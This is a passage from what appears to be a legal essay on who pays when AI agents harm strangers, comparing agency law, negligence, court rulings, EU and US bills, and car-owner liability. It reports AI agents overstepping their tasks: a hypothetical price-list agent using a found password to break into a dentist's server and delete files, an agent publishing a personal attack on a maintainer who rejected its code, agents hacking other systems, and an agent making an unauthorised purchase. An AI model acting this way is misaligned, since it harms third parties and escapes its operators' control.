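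Seng and Tan (2021) build on these comments in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a National University of Singapore working paper, to argue that software is an instrument of whoever uses it. They borrow the Restatement's example of a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch beer on credit from the neighbourhood shop. The owner has to pay even when the dog sets off without a command, because the owner is buying the beer through the dog. The Restatement based the example on a 1975 Massachusetts robbery case, in which the court held that the robber's German shepherd was a dangerous weapon.

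The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law for American states, takes the same approach to contracts. Its official comments describe a program as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", but add that courts could revisit this if programs learned from experience and devised new instructions for themselves. Seng and Tan thought in 2021 that no program was truly autonomous. That is harder to defend now, but their conclusion does not depend on it. They argue that a program, however capable, cannot be an agent until the law makes it a person.

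Treating the software as the user's tool helps the other party to a contract, who can hold the user to terms agreed through the software. It helps the user when the software harms a stranger, because vicarious liability requires that someone other than the principal committed a wrong, and a tool cannot commit one. The user is then liable only for negligence in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring the software.

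Lior agrees that software cannot be liable but draws the opposite conclusion. Lior compares an AI system to a servant who will never have any money, and argues that the law should disregard the system and hold the principal strictly liable, as it does an employer. Since there is no other wrongdoer, Lior calls the principal's liability primary instead of vicarious, and notes that a principal can insure against vicarious liability but not against this kind of primary liability. If insurers followed that distinction, the dental practice could collect only from the bicycle shop's own assets.

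The proposal also leaves open who the principal is, which could be, for example, the owner, operator, user, designer or programmer. Israeli law emphasises who sent the agent on its mission, while the Restatement emphasises control. Lior prefers control and would have courts decide case by case. If a shopping mall's patrol robot runs over an infant, the mall is probably the principal, but the robot's designer is a principal too if it knew of the malfunction and had not updated the software. Each would then be liable for the whole loss, so damages would not be split into shares too small to justify supervision. But the incentive depends on principals expecting to pay, which is difficult if they learn only in court whether they had enough control.

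Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong. A user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. That instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Courts have long dealt with such questions about human agents. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as rewarding good agents and punishing bad ones, will work on systems whose decisions people cannot interpret.

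Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, would apply agency law to AI agents only by analogy. The law controls human agents partly through the threat that a disloyal agent may lose pay or owe damages, which would not deter software.

This difference weakens one of the law's few direct incentives for traceability. Under §§ 6.02 and 6.03, a human agent who makes a contract without naming the principal normally becomes a party to it and can be sued if nobody performs it, which gives human agents a strong reason to name the person they work for. An AI agent loses nothing by leaving the principal unnamed, and the other side gains no second party that could pay.

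Desai and Riedl would replace such incentives with engineering. An AI agent can buy something only if the seller's systems accept its requests, often through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. Sellers can therefore require information about whose agent it is and what it is allowed to do, but this does not protect strangers such as the dental practice.

### When the agent uses a method nobody imagined

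The exception for frolics makes sense because employees have lives outside their jobs. Lior argues that AI systems do not, since they work for their principals from the moment they are switched on until they are switched off. Their typical fault is excessive loyalty, which leads them to take bizarre or extreme measures to complete a task. Lior cites an observer who saw humanoid robots try to touch their left ear with their right hand by going through the head. If Lior is right, nothing an AI agent does is an independent course of conduct, and the exception never excuses the principal. The instrument view has the same effect, since a tool has no purposes of its own.

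*Acting with AI* disagrees, and would often excuse the user. It sorts harmful steps by how they relate to the user's plan. In pure tool use, a person directs every step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies. In joint planning, the person sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. In drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. A court would classify a step by reading the agent's log. The step counts as joint planning if a chain of subgoals or actions connects it to the user's goal, even if the user never authorised it, and as drift otherwise.

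*Acting with AI* compares an agent to an independent contractor when the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps. The user is then generally not liable for the method, and liability falls on the developer or deployer that enabled the agent to do harm without asking anyone. The paper compares drift to a frolic, so the user's vicarious liability ends and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

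A single incident can involve both categories. In February 2026 an AI agent with a setup like OpenClaw's submitted code to a software project. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and had not read the attack before it was published. *Acting with AI* classifies the delegation as joint planning and the writing of the attack as a move towards drift. How much the operator should pay would depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs.

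If the log shows that the agent entered the dental server as a step towards updating the price list, the bicycle shop is like a client whose contractor behaved badly. If the log shows no connection, the agent was on a frolic. In both cases the dental practice would have to seek compensation mainly from someone else, although the shop would probably have been liable if a human clerk had done the same thing to finish the price list.

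| How a court might see the agent | What the dental practice must prove against the shop | Does the unexpected method help the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary employee | The break-in was a wrong and part of the job | Only if the agent had left the job altogether |
| A servant with no life of its own (Lior) | The shop controlled the agent, and the agent did the harm | No |
| An instrument (Seng and Tan) | The shop was careless in choosing, testing, operating or monitoring it | Only if it makes the harm harder to foresee |
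| An independent contractor (*Acting with AI*, joint planning) | The shop chose or approved the method, or was careless itself | Yes |
| An employee on a frolic (*Acting with AI*, drift) | Little is open to it; the claim is against the developer | Yes |

The comparison with a frolic is the weakest part of this scheme. Under the Restatement, an employer is not liable for a frolic because the employee was not trying to serve the employer. *Acting with AI* instead makes liability depend on whether the log links the act to the task. But a program that loses track of its task is malfunctioning, not pursuing purposes of its own, so the reason for excusing an employer does not apply to the program's principal.

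The scheme could also weaken the incentive to keep control, because a user would pay less the further the agent strayed and the vaguer the instructions were. Someone who typed "sort out my prices" and left the agent unattended could be better protected than someone who dictated the method. *Acting with AI* limits this by treating users who knowingly let an agent run without confirmations as partly at fault. It also has a good reason to focus on developers, who can add a confirmation step before risky actions for all their users at once.

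That reason is convincing for a company that sells access to a finished agent. It fits the bicycle shop less well, because the owner installed an open-source agent and chose to let it read the shop's mailbox. Under the scheme, the owner might count as the deployer who equipped the agent, and be liable after all.

### What reasonable supervision means

Most of these approaches leave principals liable for their own negligence, so much depends on what courts would expect of them. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the fullest analysis and starts with the duty of care. A victim must show that the defendant owed them this duty before carelessness matters. The duty can come from the defendant's relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient, but using AI does not by itself create a duty. People also have a general duty to take care when their conduct risks physical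 harm to others, but courts sometimes limit recovery for purely economic loss. The dental practice lost records and working time, and had no earlier relationship with the shop. Its claim could therefore fail before a court considered how the shop had supervised its agent.

If there is a duty, courts can apply a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under this test, a company would be negligent if it skipped supervision that costs $6,000 a year and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, but not if it skipped a further check that costs another $6,000 and prevents only $1,000.

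Herbosch asks whether the deployer could reasonably rely on this agent for this job. The deployer has to choose a suitable agent and then supervise it. Supervision can mean reading every output, checking only the notable ones, or reviewing only overall performance. It also matters how closely the supervisor examines the agent's reasoning. A doctor can compare a program's reading of a scan with her own, but people without such training may have to rely on the agent's explanation alone, which is a reason for them to choose an agent that explains itself clearly.

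Herbosch would slightly relax the standard for people who oversee repetitive work, because human attention lapses. People who must keep overriding warnings tend to ignore the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. But doing better than a human is not a complete defence. A doctor who uses an outdated program may be negligent even if it outperforms most doctors, because better programs are available. The standard therefore rises as the technology improves.

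The bicycle shop's agent works unattended at night, so reasonable supervision would consist mostly of decisions the owner makes beforehand, such as how much of the mailbox the agent can read and whether it must ask before using a new password or deleting files. No trade custom yet establishes what a small shop should do, but Seng and Tan argue that courts can set a standard without one, as they do for other dangerous machines. Seng and Tan would also make negligence easier for victims to prove, by requiring principals to disclose how the agent works and sometimes by presuming negligence when the defendant controlled whatever failed.

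Herbosch argues that negligence law can cope with AI, against writers who think it cannot because nobody can predict what AI will do. The defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A driver, for example, need not foresee which pedestrian will step into the road. Herbosch assumes AI systems that do specific tasks with readily identifiable risks, and accepts that greater autonomy could change this. An agent that reads email and runs commands can already cause a much wider range of harms. But published incidents make such harms easier to foresee, and after those at PocketOS and Hugging Face, the agent's owner can hardly claim that the misuse of a stray password was unforeseeable.

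That leaves the question Hawthorne raised in October 2026, whether negligence works when reasonable care cannot remove the risk, such as the $5,000 a year of expected harm that remains in the hospital example. Herbosch's partial answer is that if nobody can supervise an agent effectively, courts should ask whether it was reasonable to use it at all, and to keep using it. Courts could then find negligence without a failure of supervision, but only if they were willing to examine what the agent was worth to its user.

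Herbosch still opposes strict liability for deployers as too inflexible. Herbosch thinks deployers should owe more when the developer has told them more about the agent, and that in simple cases, where they know everything relevant, the ideal rule may come close to strict liability. Herbosch also worries that full liability would discourage uses of AI that benefit outsiders, such as safer cars or drug research. Updating a bicycle shop's price list has few such benefits.

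Herbosch rejects strict liability for deployers, but a page earlier calls it necessary for both developers and deployers, because victims who never chose to use the AI can usually do little to protect themselves. For someone in the dental practice's position, the earlier argument is more persuasive.

### What courts and tribunals have decided

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the chatbot case that Schneier cites, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Desai and Riedl see that defence as a warning that companies could use software as a shield against liability if the law began to treat it as a person. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, rather than vicariously liable for the chatbot. The airline owed its customer reasonable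 care to make sure that its information was accurate, and had not taken it.

The ruling is therefore closer to Seng and Tan's view than to Lior's. It gives a victim little help against a careful principal. It also concerned a customer who had relied on what the company told him, whereas the dental practice did not rely on anything the bicycle shop said.

Most of the older decisions about automated systems concern contracts. An American appeals court held in 1933 that a coin-operated gas meter could complete a sale with no employee present, and English judges later said much the same about the ticket machine at a car park. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a trading program had bought cryptocurrency at mistaken exchange rates. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the purchases were binding, although one judge dissented on whether the mistake undid the contracts. In all these cases, both sides had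 chosen to deal with each other.

Other rulings involve people who used the AI themselves. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers for filing a brief that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT, and for continuing to defend it. The lawyers were at fault for abandoning their own duty to check. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that most of a lawsuit against the companies behind a companion chatbot could proceed. The victim was a user of the chatbot.

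The German decision of June 2026 against Google may be closer to a case where an AI harms strangers, since a false search summary can hurt people who never use the search engine. But as in Moffatt, nobody had to trace the AI to its owner.

When Seng and Tan discuss the deaths of strangers, the deaths involve vehicles. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber settled with her family, so no court decided who was liable to them.

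None of these decisions settled whether someone who runs an AI agent must compensate a stranger it harms. The software maintainer an agent attacked in February 2026 was such a stranger. The operator's instructions to that agent became public only because the operator came forward.

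## Whom the new statutes and bills would hold liable

Courts have so far left open who is liable for harm caused by AI agents, but legislatures could settle the question by statute. Since 2020, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have drafted several proposals, and their focus has shifted from the people who run AI systems to the companies that build them.

### Europe's plan for operators

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution containing a complete draft regulation on liability for AI. It is probably the closest any legislature has come to writing the incentive claim into law. The draft made two kinds of operator liable. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running a system and benefits from running it, as the bicycle shop does. A backend operator continuously shapes the system's features and supplies data and essential support, as a company that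 hosts and updates the shop's agent would. Parliament compared an operator with the owner of a car, who also controls a risk, and noted that the operator is often the first party a victim can see.

The draft imposed strict liability on operators of high-risk systems. Operators could not plead that the system had acted autonomously, and only force majeure excused them. It also required frontend operators to buy liability insurance. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. If one operation of a system harmed several people, the cap applied to their combined compensation.

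A cap on damages affects incentives in the same way as a limit on the operator's assets. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 2% chance each year of doing €10 million of damage to the records of several hospitals, and supervision cuts the chance to 0.5%. Supervision then prevents €150,000 of expected harm a year, but if damages are capped at €1 million, it saves the operator only €15,000 a year in expected damages. If supervision cost €20,000 a year, the operator would go without it.

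The shop's price-list agent would probably not have counted as high-risk. For systems that were not high-risk, the draft kept liability based on fault but presumed the operator was at fault unless it showed that it had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. The dental practice would have had to prove only that the shop's agent deleted the folder. A shop owner who never checked the agent's activity, or kept no record of checking, would have lost the case. The operator also had to pay if an outsider had tampered with the system and the victim could not trace the outsider or collect damages from the outsider.

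These rules gave operators good reasons to keep control of their agents. They did less for traceability, because the draft didn't require an agent to carry its operator's identity, and a victim who couldn't find the operator gained nothing from the reversed burden of proof.

The Parliament cannot introduce legislation, but the European Commission can, and in September 2022 it responded with a milder proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

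The argument has since reopened. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, named several members of the Parliament who think the recent break-ins by AI agents exposed gaps in the law. One of them, Axel Voss, had steered the 2020 proposal through the Parliament. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the EU's AI Act is enough. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce that act against the makers of general-purpose models, including by fining them. Fines may make developers more careful, but they don't compensate victims.

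### The revised Product Liability Directive

Europe did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court presumes the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

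The directive places no liability on people who merely use a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as a manufacturer, but installing an agent and giving it a mailbox would hardly qualify. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. That might cover the agent the shop installed, but not a commercial model that the agent runs on.

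The dental practice would get nothing in any case, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive therefore leaves out much of the harm that agents have done so far, which has fallen on companies and public bodies.

Its effect on control is mixed. Manufacturers can normally escape liability for defects that arose after they released a product, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or missing security updates within their control. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so a developer that can still change an agent after selling it remains liable for longer than one that has cut the connection. Kolt quotes a similar warning about operators who avoid liability by not controlling their programs.

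### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would bar Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The law does not make anyone liable who wasn't already. A victim still has to prove negligence or whatever else the claim requires, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's share of the fault. The shop owner could not tell a California court "the agent decided to do it", but could argue that no reasonable shopkeeper would have expected a price-list program to break into a dentist's server. Lawyers can often rephrase the first argument as the second, so the law may affect how defendants plead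 more than how cases are decided.

California's AB 316 does remove one incentive to let an agent stray. An owner there gains nothing by showing that the agent acted on its own, and doing so may even raise the question of why nobody was watching it. *Acting with AI* would excuse users for harm that an agent does while drifting from its task, a rule that would be hard to reconcile with AB 316.

### Why hacking law fits agents badly

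Breaking into a server is a crime as well as a civil wrong. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites guidance that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants knew, when they acted, the facts that made their access unauthorised. Prosecutors would probably struggle to prove this of the shop owner, who was asleep when the agent logged in and had never heard of the dental practice.

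AI companies whose models have broken into other organisations' systems can make the same reply, since no employee told the models to do it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not turn to the current statute for such cases. He also doubted that amending it would help, since laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology.

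Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. Kajunju argues that after the first few incidents, companies know what their agents can do, so another break-in is at least a knowing one. Kajunju seems right that companies would know their agents sometimes break into computers, but prosecutors have to prove something closer to knowledge that a particular login was unauthorised.

Victims can also sue under the act, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, but they have to show that the defendant violated it, so intent matters in civil suits as well. The same provision rules out suits over negligent software design. The statute therefore works best against people who deliberately use agents to break in, and they have the most reason to hide.

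### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced the bill, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported a day later that they planned to. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

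The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and apply different tests to operators and developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face it if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

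The test for developers is close to ordinary negligence. After the incidents of 2026, few makers of advanced models could deny knowing that their agents can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the precautions were reasonable. Operators could avoid liability much more easily. The shop owner would not be liable, however carelessly he had set up the agent, because he didn't know that it would break into anything.

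Making liability depend on knowledge could even discourage supervision. An operator who reads the logs and sees the agent trying passwords it has found becomes liable if he lets it continue, while one who never opens the logs lacks the knowledge that would make him liable. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but they don't extend this to ordinary inattention.

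Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the bill differently, as making users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Under that standard, an owner who had read about the deleted database at PocketOS and still gave an agent a mailbox full of passwords might be liable, so a prudent owner would restrict the agent before starting it. The bill's final wording will therefore determine whether it gives small operators any incentive to restrict their agents.

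Other features of the bill would strengthen the incentives for those it does cover. Murphy said executives could go to prison, which would deter even people with few assets. An attorney general can also pursue a break-in too small to be worth a private lawsuit, and can demand records that victims cannot get.

### Bills that would change who pays

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, leaves the hacking statute aside in her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. She released it on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced, according to a release in Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers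 would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Of all these texts, it would probably help the dental practice most, because the practice could claim without showing that anyone had been careless.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would hold developers liable for defective design and failure to warn. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, deployers would be liable only if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that even then, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent.

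That exception gives deployers a reason to choose developers whom victims can find and who can pay damages. The bill's table of contents on congress.wiki also lists a registration requirement for foreign AI providers, with a public registry. Both provisions keep developers traceable, but neither connects an agent with the deployer that runs it.

The Trump America AI Act, a broader discussion draft, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This duty could help the dental practice, whose claim might otherwise fail because the shop owed it no duty of care.

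| Text | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Incentive for the people who run agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament draft (2020, never law) | Operators | Harm; for systems that aren't high-risk, the operator must disprove fault | Strong reason to keep control, weaker above the caps |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (from 9 December 2026) | Manufacturers | Defect, damage and causal link, with help from presumptions | None |
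| California AB 316 (in force) | Whoever existing law makes liable | Usually negligence | Autonomy is no excuse |
| AI LEAD Act (2025 bill) | Developers; deployers who modify or misuse | Usually a defect or a failure to warn | Reason to pick a solvent developer and leave the product alone |
| Hawley-Murphy (announced October 2026) | Developers and operators | Developer: lack of reasonable precautions. Operator: knowledge, or perhaps recklessness | Weak, and possibly a reason not to look |
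| CLAIM Act (2026 discussion draft) | Developers | That the developer's agent did the harm | None |

None of these texts gives users a stronger incentive to be identifiable than to hide. Two other American proposals aim at traceability and control without relying on liability. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). A registry would help the dental practice only if the shop had a reason to register.

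Lawmakers could also offer protection from liability as an incentive. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) examines offering companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Similarly, offering users immunity or a cap on damages if their agents are registered and keep logs would directly reward identifiable principals, but victims could recover less compensation.

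### The case for making developers pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the fullest case for strict developer liability. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that courts or legislatures should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Because some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, he proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens.

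One reason to hold developers liable is that they control the model. Suppose 10,000 companies run the agent from the hospital example without supervision. If the developer added a confirmation step for all of them that reduced the risk as much as supervision would, it would prevent $150 million of expected harm a year. Supervising the agents individually would cost the companies $60 million a year, and many would not do it.

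Haykel recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had built Operator to ask before any purchase, but the safeguard failed. OpenAI, unlike the reporter, could have repaired it. Such failures happen even when developers take precautions, so a negligence rule might leave nobody liable for them.

Developers also have more money than a bicycle shop, so liability gives them a reason to prevent much larger accidents. A developer that sells to thousands of shops will face such claims regularly, so it knows it will pay.

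The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would hold makers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when all the relevant choices were made inside a few laboratories, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller firms that can neither test nor repair the underlying model.

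The main objection to holding developers liable is that they can't see how people deploy their agents. The developer doesn't know that the shop's mailbox contains a web designer's password, or that the owner switched off the confirmations. If the developer pays for all the harm, the owner saves nothing by supervising the agent. Like an insurer that can't observe supervision, the developer then has to raise the price for careful and careless customers alike, and some customers give up agents that would be worth running under supervision.

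How much force this has depends on the product. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers sees each request. It can refuse to let customers disable confirmations, and it can charge careless customers more or drop them. If it can recover the cost of an accident from the customer who caused it, it has a commercial reason to check who its customers are. Developer liability could therefore produce the traceability that none of the bills requires of users. Nobody has yet tested this on AI companies.

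Strict developer liability would not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download. 葉 notes that users can run these models on their own hardware and remove the safety restrictions. The developers can't see how people use the models, can't repair copies already in circulation, and have no customers to charge. Under strict liability, they would have to either pay for harm that strangers cause or stop publishing their models. Some of the most capable of these developers are Chinese companies, against which an American judgment might not be enforceable.

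According to LaCasse, Ohm proposed strict liability for both developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to death or serious physical injury, and a right for consumers to sue both under the hacking statute. This preserves the user's incentive to supervise, provided that each defendant is liable for the whole loss.

### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration also wants liability, but under existing laws. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that these work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The White House has also had AI executives sign a safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding". In October its Super Intelligence Force told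 companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) offers a reasonable argument for this. It compares making people pay after an accident with telling them in advance what precautions to take. Lawsuits work better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, which is clearly true of AI laboratories, and they cost nothing to administer until something goes wrong. Ohm, who also wants new statutes, praised the common law at the hearing for adapting old principles of liability to new situations.

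But Shavell's comparison also lists conditions that favour regulation, namely when injurers cannot pay for the harm and when they are likely to escape a lawsuit. The large developers that Bessent had in mind are mostly solvent and easy to find, but the people who run agents, whom his statement doesn't mention, often are not.

Existing law may not hold the developers liable either. Haykel notes that American courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, which keeps it outside strict product liability. The hacking statute requires intent, and a negligence claim may fail because there is no duty of care. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that relying on liability sets up a fight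 over who pays.

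## What a century of vehicle-owner liability shows

For more than a hundred years, courts and legislatures have made car owners pay for harm that other people cause with their cars, much as the liability discussed here would make principals pay for harm their AI agents cause. The rules vary by place, mainly in what the victim has to prove.

### The legal forms

Florida's judges created owner liability themselves. In *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a motor vehicle on a public highway is a "dangerous instrumentality", so an owner who entrusts one to someone else must pay for injuries that person negligently causes. The court was extending an older doctrine about objects that everyone knew to be "potent sources of danger", a phrase it repeated in a 2012 opinion (on FindLaw) that extended the doctrine again, to a farm tractor.

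A Florida appeals court explained in *Jordan v. Kelson* that this liability rests on the practical fact that a car can kill, so an owner who agrees to someone's driving it should answer for how they drive. The liability doesn't depend on employment. If a firm lends its van to an employee for a wedding, the firm is liable for a careless crash on the way, even though agency law would usually treat the trip as a frolic, meaning a personal trip outside the scope of employment.

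*The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), a law review note, describes American cases in which a careless driver with no money was driving a parent's car and the usual rules on employers and principals did not make the parent liable. Courts in other states stretched those rules to cover the parent, and only Florida's courts based the parent's liability on the danger of the car.

Legislatures in other states passed permissive-use statutes, which make owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with their permission. New York's has no cap, while the owner's liability under California's is capped, for decades at $15,000 for one person's injuries. Florida later capped liability under its own rule for people who lend their cars, at $100,000 for one person's injuries and $300,000 for a crash, plus up to $500,000 for economic losses if the driver has too little insurance.

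Germany has the strictest of these rules. Section 7 of its Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) requires a motor vehicle's keeper to pay if its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. Only force majeure excuses the keeper. German courts define the keeper as whoever uses the vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, even if someone else legally owns it. The driver is also liable unless he proves that he was not at fault. The act caps this liability at €5 million for the deaths and injuries in one event and €1 million for property damage. To recover more, the victim has to prove fault under general law.

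In Florida and New York, a victim who sues the owner must still show that the driver was careless. If either state extended its rule to AI agents, the dental practice would have to prove that the software's conduct was wrongful, as under vicarious liability. Under § 7, the victim need only show that the harm came from the vehicle's operation. A version of § 7 for agents would let the practice claim compensation without proving that anyone did wrong, although lawmakers would have to decide whether a deleted folder counts as damaged property.

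### What happens after a crash

Owner liability has always depended on other institutions. Suppose the bicycle shop is in Germany, and one night its delivery van scrapes the dentist's parked car, doing €3,000 of damage. The driver leaves, but a neighbour writes down the number plate.

The plate can be traced to a name because § 1 of the act bars vehicles from public roads until an authority has registered them and issued a plate. The dentist can then claim from the shop without knowing who drove the van or showing that anyone drove badly. German law also requires keepers to carry liability insurance and lets victims claim from the insurer directly. A teaching outline from Universität Augsburg lists three usual claims after a crash, against the keeper, the driver and the insurer. After paying, the insurer can raise the shop's premium and reclaim a limited sum from the driver who fled.

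| What the dentist needs | What supplies it | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A trace of the van | Its physical presence, and a plate that anyone nearby can read | The dentist would have a scratched car and no lead |
| The name behind the plate | Registration | The plate would be a meaningless number |
| A rule that this person must pay | Keeper liability | The dentist would have to find the driver and prove carelessness |
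| Money | Compulsory insurance | The dentist could collect only what the shop had |

Keeper liability supplies only the third row. The rest comes from vehicle design, a state registry and an insurance market. Criminal law protects the registry. Anyone who covers or alters a plate, or knowingly drives with a false one, faces up to a year in prison, and plate makers must notify the authority and keep records of the plates. A keeper who lets an unlicensed person drive faces the same maximum sentence, which gives even a keeper with no money to lose a reason to control the car.

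If nobody reads the plate, the victim may still receive compensation, because every EU country has a body that pays people injured by unidentified vehicles. But that compensation gives the driver who got away no reason to take more care.

### Rental companies and rental scooters

Owner liability becomes harder to defend when the owner is a company with thousands of cars. Many people now lease their cars and never acquire legal title, according to an article in the journal of The Florida Bar. The legal owner may then be a finance company that has no say in how the lessee drives.

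In August 2005 Congress passed the Graves Amendment as part of a highway bill. The law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, bars states from holding companies that rent or lease out vehicles liable merely because they own them. It protects only firms in that business that were not negligent and committed no crime. Supporters argued that rental firms could not control how their customers drove, and that owner liability in a minority of states raised costs for customers and threatened small firms that had done nothing wrong.

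A federal court in Ocala ruled in Garcia v. Vanguard Car Rental that the amendment overrode every Florida owner-liability claim against rental companies, according to the trade magazine Auto Rental News. States can still require owners to carry insurance. A congressman tried to repeal the amendment in 2010. The Truck Renting and Leasing Association opposed his proposal, and a House committee finished its work on the bill without including it (Automotive Fleet, 2010).

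The argument about control has some force, because a rental firm sees little of how a customer drives. But the firm chooses its customers, and the Graves Amendment removed its reason to be choosier than negligence law requires. The amendment also exempted the owners who were easiest to find and best able to pay. A parent in New York who lends a car to a daughter is still liable for her negligence, while a national rental company is not liable for a customer's negligence merely because it owns the car. Companies that host agents for paying customers could ask legislators for the same exemption on the same grounds.

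Germany moved in the opposite direction in 2026. Its act had exempted vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, including electric scooters, from keeper liability. The scooters carried insurance plates, and the rental firms that were the keepers of most scooters on city streets were easy to find. But an insurer owes only what its customer or the rider owes, so the victim had to find the rider and prove carelessness. Tageblatt's *Unfälle mit E-Rollern* (2026) opens with a rider who has gone by the time anyone asks who will pay. Auto Bild's *Künftig haften auch E-Scooter-Vermieter für Schäden* reports that many people hurt by rental scooters received no compensation.

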